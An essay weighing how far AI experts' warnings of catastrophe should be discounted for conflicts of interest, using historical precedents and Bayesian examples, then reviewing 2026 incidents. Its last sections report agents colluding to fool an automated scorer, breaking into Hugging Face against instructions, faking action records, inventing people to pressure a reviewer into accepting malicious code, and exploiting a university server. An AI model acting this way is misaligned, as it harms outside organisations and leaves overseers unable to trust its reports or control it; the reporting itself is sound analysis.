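AI companies' shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Nvidia lost 25.5 percent of its value in November, its worst month since April 2022, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had its worst November since the 2008 financial crisis, according to CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává*. AI shares fell again on 4 December, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's sales had stopped growing and were about 20 percent below its target. Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* attributes much of the shortfall to the weak debut of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

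If the fall becomes a crash, it will not prove that the warnings were hype, though many people will say it does. In the dot-com crash, between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq lost almost 80 percent of its value. Pets.com, which sold pet food online, closed within a year of listing its shares, and Amazon's shares fell by more than 90 percent. Investors had paid far too much and expected profits far too early, but they were right that people would soon shop, bank and date on the internet.

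A share price depends on how much money one company will make, and when. Investors in an AI company can lose everything because a rival sells the same thing more cheaply, and cheaper AI would if anything spread faster. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI, expects AI to transform the economy but also says "we're also in a bubble". Thornhill (2025), who quotes him in *AI's double bubble trouble*, distinguishes a financial bubble, in which people overpay for shares, from an industrial one, in which they build too much of something useful. He suspects that AI is both. Even Scherer, who thinks the warnings of extinction are speculation, writes that a crash is likely whether or not AI proves transformative, because many loans for data centres fall due within a few years. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* makes the more modest point that one company's disappointing sales do not show that demand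 for AI has collapsed.

A crash would still affect the danger, because training new models takes a great deal of money. It might slow AI more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. Telephone companies that went bankrupt in 2001 left cables in the ground that others used for decades. But about a third of AI spending goes on things like specialised chips, and Thornhill cites an estimate that these stay useful for the most advanced work for only about three years. Someone who fears AI catastrophe might welcome a crash, since it would give people more time to prepare.

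Sceptics of AI have also made poor forecasts. In May 2024 the Nobel laureate economist Paul Romer compared confidence in AI to the cryptocurrency bubble and said that in two years people would probably conclude that "we overestimated where it was going". He thought AI would run short of data to learn from, according to Bloomberg's *Nobel laureate Romer says AI hype risks repeat of crypto bubble*. Two years later the models were far better than those he was talking about. The fall in share prices came after his deadline and was not caused by a halt in progress.

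Some people who dismiss the warnings declared victory in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August after much boasting, and it disappointed many users. David Sacks announced that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Garrison Lovely then interviewed 20 people who work on AI safety and governance. He reports in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that most of them now expected dangerous systems slightly later, but thought the case for worrying had not changed. Stuart Russell told him that it "isn't about imminence". Russell is right that a danger can be real and distant, but people who give a warning with no date cannot expect much credit for not having been proved wrong, because nothing could prove them wrong. A forecast with a date, such as Coxon's that AI could kill everyone by 2030, can at least be checked.

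### Scientists who warned about their own fields

Since the people in question are giving warnings, it seems fairer to compare them with other scientists who warned about their own work.

The physicist Leo Szilard was an insider who predicted something terrible and unprecedented, the atomic bomb. He worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, soon after Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus and the most eminent expert in the field, wrongly dismissed the hope of useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Fearing a bomb, Szilard urged other physicists in early 1939 to keep their results secret, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build such a weapon. The United States tested one in 1945.

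The physicists' other fears proved less accurate. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. Hans Bethe and others calculated that it could not. After the war many physicists thought that only a world government could prevent a nuclear war, but eighty years have passed without either, perhaps partly through luck. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew enough physics to settle the question about the atmosphere by calculation, but nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

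Biologists gave a more reassuring example. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, asked scientists worldwide to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. Researchers complied, and in February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under strict safety rules. Authorities relaxed the rules in the following years as experiments showed that the bacteria were much less dangerous than feared. Watson came to think the alarm had been a mistake. Another signatory, Herbert Boyer, had no company to promote when he signed the warning, since he co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech only in 1976.

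The biologists were sincere and gave up months of their own research, but the danger was much smaller than they thought. Critics of AI warnings could use this example more often, because it is a much closer parallel to AI than bitcoin is. It also reflects poorly on AI companies, because the biologists stopped their work before asking whether it was safe to continue, which the frontier companies have never agreed to do.

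The fear of "grey goo" is the closest match for the critics' argument. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of building machines out of individual molecules, warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that tiny robots able to copy themselves might consume all life on Earth. Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the fear famous in a magazine essay in 2000. Nobody has built such a robot, and the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, replied that they were physically impossible. In 2004 Drexler himself wrote with Chris Phoenix that manufacturing with molecules did not require self-copying robots, and that an accident with them was unlikely.

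Superintelligence resembles grey goo in that nobody has built it, and the danger would come from a machine that improves or copies itself without human help. The two were much more alike in 2000 than they are now. Drexler had drawings and calculations but no working robot, while AI researchers have machines that have written software, proved theorems and broken into another company's servers. Those machines fall well short of superintelligence, but they make it harder to argue that it is physically impossible.

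### AI's own record

AI researchers have also been making forecasts for about seventy years, and the early ones were much too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, about thirty years late. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised, and the government cut its support.

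Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent people now warning about AI, made a similar mistake. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. But hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. Hinton understood how quickly software would learn to recognise images, but he overlooked how much else a radiologist does. Forecasts of catastrophe also depend on much more than what a model can do in a test.

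Since about 2020, however, forecasters have more often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

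The forecasts have therefore erred in both directions. Simon's forecasts, which some people use to dismiss today's, were mostly wrong about dates. Computers did eventually master chess and prove new theorems. If today's warnings about superintelligence contain a similar error, the danger will come later than the people giving them expect. That delay would be very welcome, but it would not make them wrong about the danger. Still, nobody should put much trust in the specific years that AI researchers predict.

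### How the choice of comparison decides the answer

A simple calculation shows how much an estimate depends on the reference class. Pierre-Simon Laplace, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proposed a rule for estimating the chance of success from a short record. If *s* of the last *n* attempts succeeded, the estimated chance that the next one succeeds is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short run of failures never produces an estimate of zero.

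| Reference class | Claims that came true | Estimate for the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| Promises about cryptocurrency and the metaverse | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Scientists' warnings about nuclear bombs, altered bacteria and grey goo | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| Warnings that humanity is about to end | 0 of 50, for example | 2% |

These percentages are not reliable estimates of AI risk, because the records are tiny and the scoring is easy to dispute. The second estimate falls to 20 percent if the physicists were warning that nuclear weapons would destroy civilisation, which has not happened. It rises to 60 percent if the rules agreed at Asilomar prevented an accident, because the biologists were then right. People who already have an opinion about AI can find respectable precedents to support it.

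If a warning of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be alive to record it. People can therefore only observe that no such warning has come true, whether these warnings are usually foolish or humanity has been lucky. The record of failed prophecies is a good reason to distrust prophets who offer no mechanism that others can examine, but a much weaker reason to distrust a warning that includes one.

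A better way to choose is to ask why the earlier claims failed. Blockchain disappointed because banks and ordinary databases already did most of what it offered, and the metaverse because few people wanted to spend their days in a headset. AI has already passed the point where either problem would have stopped it. The fear of altered bacteria faded because researchers tested them and found them feeble, and the fear of grey goo faded because nobody had a reason to build it. The warnings about AI could fail in similar ways if superintelligence proves easy to control or too difficult to build. But companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to make AI more capable, so a lack of interest in building it is unlikely to end the danger, as it did with grey goo.

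## How much should an interested expert's warning be discounted?

Some defenders of the warnings think it is a mistake to examine shareholdings, resignations and old predictions at all, because none of them can show that AI is safe. Philosophers call dismissing a claim because of its origin the genetic fallacy. The writer C. S. Lewis described a similar habit in the 1940s. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, he complains that people assume an opponent is wrong and then explain how he became so silly. Lewis called this "Bulverism", after an imaginary boy named Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father insist that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only said so because he was a man. Lewis's remedy was to "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why".

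A claim can be true whatever the speaker's motives for making it. Even if Anthropic wanted to sell shares, it wouldn't follow that people could control a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that readers can learn a little from an executive's incentives about how far to trust the executive, but not much about the danger itself, and they urge readers to examine the arguments instead.

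That is good advice for anyone with the time and training to follow it, but most people hear the warnings as testimony. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that a risk above 10 percent was not unreasonable, the presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god", as Prospect recounts. She had a Nobel laureate's word but no argument to examine. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on reputation too, since the same reply to the charge of hype mentions Hinton's Nobel Prize and the most cited living scientist. If listeners can count a speaker's standing in favor of a warning, they can also discount the warning for a conflict of interest.

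### When it is fair to ask about the witness

David Hitchcock, a philosopher at McMaster University, argues in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* that pointing to a vested interest is usually not a fallacy. His example is a 2005 talk on climate change in which the speaker showed a slide saying that people with much to lose were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. When Hitchcock asked what the audience should conclude, the speaker answered that the critics were not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth. The speaker later agreed with Hitchcock's suggestion, made by email, that such a remark usually serves as a warning to examine an argument very carefully, and said he had wanted the audience to note an author's affiliation as well as the quality of the citations. Hitchcock thinks this is a perfectly good reason to mention a vested interest, and that doing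 so would be a mistake only if it were offered as proof that the critics were wrong.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when she cannot judge the subject herself. He lists five things she can look at: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of each one's competence, their interests and biases, and their past records. Interests are often the easiest of these for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A patient who knew nothing about cancer could still use those figures. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends nearly the same list to policy makers for deciding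 which experts to believe when they cannot judge the claims themselves.

Goldman's advice works best when one expert has a stake and the other has none, but in the argument about AI, people on both sides often have one. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, considers cases in which every available expert may be biased or want something different from what the listener wants, and suspects that this is usual. Removing financial stakes would not make experts unbiased. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same errors of thinking as everyone else.

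Charges of bias are also easy to invent. In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander notes that people who want to colonise the Moon can be accused of having seen too many science fiction films, and people who don't can be accused of disliking technology. He thinks it helps to mention a bias if the listener did not know about it, if somebody has measured it, or if a less biased source is available. Almost everyone already knows that Altman runs an AI company, so mentioning it adds little. It was more useful to learn that Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, as are surveys that compare company researchers with academics. Alexander also raises a problem he cannot solve, which is that the person with the most at stake may know the most about the subject. The head of a frontier company, for example, has an enormous stake and sees new models before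 almost anyone else.

The philosopher Douglas Walton agrees that bias is normal in everyday argument and does not by itself discredit what someone says. His *On a razor's edge* (2014) lists questions a critic can ask about an expert's claim and explains who bears the burden of proof for each. If the critic questions the expert's personal trustworthiness, the claim stands until the critic produces some evidence against it, but an expert who is asked what evidence the claim rests on must answer or the claim fails. Under these rules, a vague suspicion about Hubinger's motives can't defeat his warning, but he does have to explain where his 10 percent comes from.

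### Weak support and contrary evidence

Discrediting a witness does not show that the witness is wrong. Pollock gives an example in *Defeasible Reasoning*. Someone who has seen only white swans has a reason to think that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that some are not. Pollock calls this a rebutting defeater, a reason to think her conclusion is false. Then Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater. It takes away her reason for believing Herbert, but it is not evidence that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. Herbert is in fact right, because there are black swans in Australia.

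A conflict of interest, like Simon's remark, can make a warning weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. A critic who claims that AI is safe needs evidence about AI itself, such as a demonstration that people can reliably control systems more capable than themselves.

### A worked example

An expert's stake usually weakens a warning without making it worthless, whereas Pollock's listener either believes Herbert or ignores him. Probabilities can express how much the stake weakens the warning. Suppose a listener, before hearing from any expert, puts the chance that the danger is real at 5 percent. The numbers in this example are invented, and the 5 percent does not come from the surveys of researchers.

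In a hypothetical example, a neutral expert (one who neither gains nor loses by speaking) warns with probability 0.6 if a technology is dangerous and 0.2 if it is not. Among 2,000 technologies, of which 100 (5 percent) are dangerous, she would warn about 60 of the dangerous ones and 380 of the 1,900 safe ones. Since 60 of her 440 warnings would be correct, a warning from her raises the listener's estimate of the chance that a technology is dangerous from 5 to about 14 percent.

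Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer more quickly:

*odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the warning if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not real. For the neutral expert, it is 0.6 / 0.2, or 3. A 5 percent probability of danger is the same as odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 3 gives 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3 / 22, or about 14 percent.

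If 100 of 2,000 technologies are dangerous, the estimate that any one of them is dangerous starts at 5 percent. An expert who gains from excitement about AI warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is not. He warns about 90 of the dangerous technologies and 1,520 of the safe ones, so his warning raises the estimate only to about 5.6 percent. Another expert, who loses money or friends by warning, warns with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it is not. Her warning raises the estimate to 24 percent. Although she stays silent about most real dangers, her warning is much stronger evidence than his because she so rarely raises a false alarm.

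| Expert | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0.2 | 14% | 2.6% |
| Gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Loses by warning | 0.3 | 0.05 | 24% | 3.7% |

Discounting a warning moves the listener back towards her original estimate, which need not be close to zero. If the interested expert were equally likely to warn whether or not the danger was real, a listener who started at 5 percent would stay there, as would one who started at 20 percent for other reasons.

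A warning lowers her estimate only if the expert is more likely to give it when there is no danger than when there is. An expert who warned with probability 0.4 about real dangers and 0.8 about imaginary ones would lower it to 2.6 percent. A company might behave this way if it hid real dangers for fear of lawsuits and advertised imaginary ones to look powerful. Tobacco companies did hide real dangers. But a critic who claims that AI companies behave this way needs evidence that their warnings are more common when there is no danger, not just evidence that the warnings are good for business.

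Much of the argument about hype is over which row of the table describes a particular speaker. Critics put Amodei in the second row. Anyone who thinks AI companies behave like tobacco companies would put most of the industry in the third. The figure of 0.8 looks too high for the heads of the largest technology firms, most of whom play down the danger, but it may fit a company that markets itself as the careful one. If the figure were 0.5 instead, an interested expert's warning would raise the estimate to 8.7 percent.

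A listener who cannot tell whether an expert is neutral or interested can average the two cases. If she thinks they are equally likely, the chance of a warning is 0.75 if the danger is real and 0.5 if it is not. A warning then raises her estimate of the chance that the danger is real to about 7.3 percent. So an unproven suspicion of bias should reduce the effect of a warning but not cancel it.

### What silence is worth

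The listener learns more from the interested expert's silence than from his warning. He stays silent about only 10 of the 100 dangerous technologies and 380 of the safe ones, so his silence lowers her estimate of the danger from 5 to about 2.6 percent. He had reason to speak either way, but he was twice as likely to stay silent if the technology was safe. If Amodei announced next year that the danger had passed, people who discount his warnings should take the announcement more seriously than another essay about the risk.

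Silence from an expert who would lose by warning is weaker evidence and lowers the estimate only to 3.7 percent, because she would probably have kept quiet in either case. Jensen Huang's reassurances may be similarly weak evidence, since he would lose chip sales if governments slowed AI down.

### Witnesses who agree

Three neutral experts who reach their views separately are far more persuasive than one. Each warning multiplies the odds by 3, so together they multiply them by 27, from 1:19 to 27:19. This raises the listener's estimate from 5 percent to about 59 percent. But if the second and third experts are repeating the first, they add no evidence, and her estimate should stay at the 14 percent justified by one warning.

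Goldman makes the general point with the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. However many disciples there are, their agreement adds no evidence, because they would agree with him just as readily if he were wrong. The same is true of a disciple who agrees with the guru only 80 percent of the time, if he is no more likely to agree when the guru is right than when he is wrong. Agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the first expert is right. Suppose a second expert, after hearing the first warn, joins in with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.5 if it is not. The two warnings together raise the estimate to about 20 percent.

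Goldman describes two ways a second expert's opinion can add to the first's. She may have separate evidence, such as another eyewitness account or experiment, or she may check the first expert's reasons for flaws he has missed and find none. Bengio seems to have tried the second way in 2023, when he asked people to convince him not to worry. The 115 million views of Coxon's thread added nothing to his testimony. Hubinger's reply added something, because he does his own alignment research, but less than an outside researcher's would have, because the two men worked for the same company and could have picked up the same mistakes there.

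Swoboda and colleagues point out that many people who signed the extinction statement in 2023 do not share the executives' interests. This makes each of their signatures more credible, but the signatures are still not independent. The signatories agreed to the same sentence, and many had read the same books and could see which famous names were already on the list. Readers therefore can't treat each signature as separate evidence and multiply the odds again for each one. The same problem applies to sceptics, who also copy each other, and to superforecasters who discuss a question for months.

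A few experts who judge independently can outweigh a larger group repeating one expert's view. If ten people repeat one neutral expert's warning, but three other neutral experts have separately looked into the danger and given no warning, the listener's estimate of its probability should fall to about 1.9 percent. Goldman gives the example of creationists, who would not become more believable than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

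He is more worried about a bias that affects a whole field. Researchers who compete for money with neighbouring fields may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders, so a novice who asked a second researcher would hear the same exaggeration. Critics make this charge against AI safety research, where many groups share a few donors. It could equally apply to AI research in general, where optimism has raised far more money. Asking more people from the same field therefore helps less than asking someone with different funding and training.

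### Talk that costs nothing

The invented probabilities leave out the possibility that an expert chooses her words to influence what the listener does. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied how much an expert can tell a listener when talking is free, nobody can check what she says, and the two want somewhat different things. Economists call such communication cheap talk, in contrast to a costly signal such as giving up shares.

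Suppose the danger is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 10, and only the expert knows the level. The listener wants his level of precaution to match the danger, but the expert always wants it to be one point higher. If he believed her exact figures, she would say 6 when the truth was 5. He would expect this and subtract a point, so she would add another, and soon he could learn nothing from her figures.

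A vaguer message can still work. She can say "low" if the danger is below 3 and "high" if it is above 3. His best response is then the middle of the range she reports, a precaution of 1.5 or 6.5. If the danger is exactly 3, she would like a precaution of 4, which is equally far from both. Below 3 she prefers his response to "low" and above 3 his response to "high", so she has no reason to lie. The more their aims differ, the less she can tell him, and once she wants 2.5 points more precaution than he does, he should ignore her.

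A moderate conflict of interest makes the details of a warning unreliable, but the general message can still be informative. If an executive puts the risk at 25 percent rather than 10, the difference may mean little, even if the general alarm means something. How far the executive's interests differ from the public's depends on the question. Executives want to survive as much as anyone else does, so their interests largely match the public's on whether AI could kill everyone, but differ much more on which companies should need a licence.

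The model fits AI only loosely. Crawford and Sobel assume that the expert knows the truth and that the listener knows what the expert wants. Nobody knows the true probability of AI catastrophe, and people disagree about which way Coxon's shares in OpenAI would have biased him. The model also does not cover an expert whose motivated reasoning has misled her as well as her listeners.

### Who counts as an expert

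All these calculations depend on the listener knowing who the experts are, an assumption Emily Bender disputes. Prospect quotes her lamenting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" and saying that people need many kinds of expertise to counter the technology companies' power. If reporters treat only AI developers as experts, a listener will hear from people with similar training and stakes, and will mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

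Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows a large number of truths about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. By that standard, nobody is yet an expert on superintelligence, because nobody has observed one. But Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the existing evidence and how leading researchers interpret it. Bengio and Russell are clearly experts on AI catastrophe in this sense, and so are some of their critics.

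The claim that AI could kill everyone also covers several subjects. Computer scientists know most about how capable the models may become and whether they will pursue goals that nobody intended. Experts in other fields are better placed to judge whether governments would notice in time, or whether a machine could make a weapon without human help. AI researchers do sometimes comment on subjects outside their own. Hinton, for example, suspects that today's AI is conscious, which Prospect says very few cognitive scientists believe. Critics' expertise is limited too. Bender's knowledge of linguistics helps her judge whether a chatbot understands what it writes, but is much less useful for judging whether people could stop a system that breaks into computers.

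Having no stake in AI does not make someone an expert, and a warning can be unbiased without being informative. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was perhaps 15 percent. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites her as one of many worried people without corporate incentives. But she is a lawyer, and if she got her figure by listening to worried researchers, it adds nothing to what they had already said.

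Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) suggests that speakers can also be sorted by the words they use. One camp describes AI's dangers in terms of safety, another ethics, and others security or economics. Sorting them this way can help a listener notice that five alarming interviews all came from one camp. It can also lead her back to Bulverism if she hears "safety", identifies the camp and dismisses the warning without considering the argument.

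### Acting on a small probability

After discounting the interested expert's warning, the listener still thinks there is a 5.6 percent chance that the danger is real, which is high if the danger is the death of everyone. People take expensive precautions against much less likely events. American regulators, for example, use a benchmark of about 1 in 10,000 per year for severe damage to a nuclear reactor's core. So even if a critic is right about how much to discount the experts' warnings, that doesn't show that governments should do nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to the stakes at the end of their reply to the charge of hype, although they think disaster is likely and don't need an argument from small probabilities.

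The obvious objection is that anyone can make up a small probability and multiply it by a huge number. American government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3,400 trillion. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth $34 trillion, more than the American economy produces in a year. Even a reduction of one in a million would justify spending $3.4 billion. Anyone who also counts the lives of future generations can make these sums as large as they like.

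Yudkowsky himself named the extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger demands money and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always raise the number of deaths until paying seems worthwhile. Because he can name any number he likes, a sensible victim should find the threat less believable as the number grows.

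Slowing AI also carries a small chance of disaster. It might delay a drug that would have stopped a deadly pandemic, or allow a dictatorship to build superintelligence first, and Amodei uses the second possibility as a reason to keep building. Someone free to invent the probability of each disaster can make the calculation favour either racing ahead or stopping completely.

These objections are a good reason to distrust any policy that depends on a particular invented number. They are a weaker reason to ignore AI catastrophe, because 5 percent is far higher than the mugger's odds, and a listener can ask for evidence about AI that she could never get about magic. She can also ask how much a proposed measure would lower the risk, which matters more than the size of the risk, and what harm the measure would do if the danger weren't real. Rules that make companies report serious incidents impose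 little burden and would be useful even if extinction were impossible. A worldwide ban on more capable models could deprive people of new medicines for years, so its supporters need much better evidence than an interested expert's word.

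## What evidence remains if nobody's word is taken?

A reader who trusts neither Amodei nor his critics can still look at what AI systems have done and who besides their makers recorded it. The evidence that depends least on AI companies comes from someone their systems attacked, or from an experiment that anyone can repeat on a public model. Findings by outside investigators who need a company's files depend more on that company, and a company's report about itself depends almost entirely on the company.

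### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events and gone to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI disclosed only on 21 July that the model was its own, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, which its engineers matched to their own logs.

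The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether that summer's incidents were a stunt to show off powerful models. In this case, a stunt would have required either Hugging Face to report a crime it knew was staged or OpenAI to commit a real crime for publicity.

The fullest account of the attackers is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI. The attackers were agents, which Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* defines as models connected to tools and designed to act on their own across many steps. The investigators explain that OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's designers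 estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks cannot be solved that way.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a shared software store where they could leave text for one another. Within hours they could produce the right answer to any task without solving it. This cheat would have succeeded, because OpenAI was not checking how they got their answers. But the agents wrote in their reasoning that the automated scorer would check this, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scoring worked.

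The instructions allowed agents to exploit only the specified flaw, and agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been using the shared store for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent still joined in. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents faked records of their own actions. The investigators found only small, obvious attempts at this, and in the cases they read, the agents wrote about fooling the scorer rather than people.

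The investigators worked on OpenAI's terms. The company set the dates they could study, supplied the transcripts and could remove anything that was not already public, though the investigators say they noted every important removal. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the reading. The investigators warn that this may have made the attackers look better coordinated or less deceptive than they were. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. OpenAI's own 37-page account, covered in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents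 hacked Hugging Face* (2026), is not independent confirmation because it drew partly on the investigators' work.

The break-in is good evidence that a large group of agents can work together for days against their instructions and get into a real company's computers. It is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to get a passing score. Most of them stopped on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The investigation's agreed scope excluded the two questions that matter most for an AI catastrophe: how training had produced this behaviour, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

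Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, later wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. That is her judgment, not one of the findings. Jacobin quotes the magazine publisher Nathan Robinson asking how AI would kill literally everyone. The investigators found nothing that answers his question.

### A government laboratory's accident

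Two weeks after the break-in, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had its own accident. On 28 July its staff noticed strange traffic leaving their systems during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, across seven models, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, but it invented several people to pressure the project's reviewer, who refused to approve the code.

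AISI has no model to sell, and its own account of the test embarrassed it. Its staff deliberately left the internet open, switched off the companies' safety filters, and did not monitor the test live. In a number of runs they also set up the task wrongly, so that it seemed impossible by legitimate means, though agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Most of the actions came from a single agent, and AISI cannot yet tell how far that agent was treating the people it contacted as part of an exercise.

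The figure of 10 in 122 is not a reliable estimate of how often agents go wrong. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its test runs for similar trouble and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found four cases. Anthropic was looking for models that had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed, whereas AISI had given its agents internet access from the start.

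Anthropic's cases are also easier to excuse, because Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, and a setup error had made that untrue. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one model stopped its attack after noting that the account it had reached had nothing to do with the exercise. It concludes that both companies' models stayed focused on their assigned tests and did not pursue independent goals. That is only partly reassuring, because a machine can do harm by pursuing exactly the goal it was given, as in Norbert Wiener's imaginary bottle factory, where such a machine bankrupted the owner.

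### What Anthropic reported about itself

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed lesser incidents in which Claude took unintended actions on outside websites, including some run by American government agencies. In one, a university's public analysis tool failed, and Claude finished its calculations by exploiting a flaw in the university's server. Claude also submitted forms it should not have, and accessed public data that normally costs money. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic describes most of this as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company judged the real-world impact "minimal". Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement because most of the affected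 organisations are unnamed.

Sceptics can check one case with a source outside the AI industry. Philadelphia's police confirm that on 18 July they received a false tip about an unsolved murder, which they flagged as spam. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had written "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the web page described no suspect. Anthropic thinks the model was filling in a form with example text and was not trying to deceive anyone. That is plausible, and it makes the tip look more like carelessness than the hidden scheming that people who fear extinction describe. But Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, which is worrying because the company might also be slow to notice something worse.

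Company disclosures can be incomplete, too. According to The Nation, Reuters revealed an attack by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki before the company acknowledged it, and outside researchers uncovered another on RubyGems, a store of widely used software. OpenAI confirmed both but called its agents' actions at RubyGems "benign". A company publicising such incidents to advertise its models would hardly have left these for others to find. METR, where two of the three Hugging Face investigators work, has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. It wants companies to log them all and let outsiders examine the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

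### Experiments that outsiders have repeated

Researchers can check an experiment by rerunning it, which they can't do with the events of July 2026. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for. When they then asked it a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming, about a fifth of its answers were alarming, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

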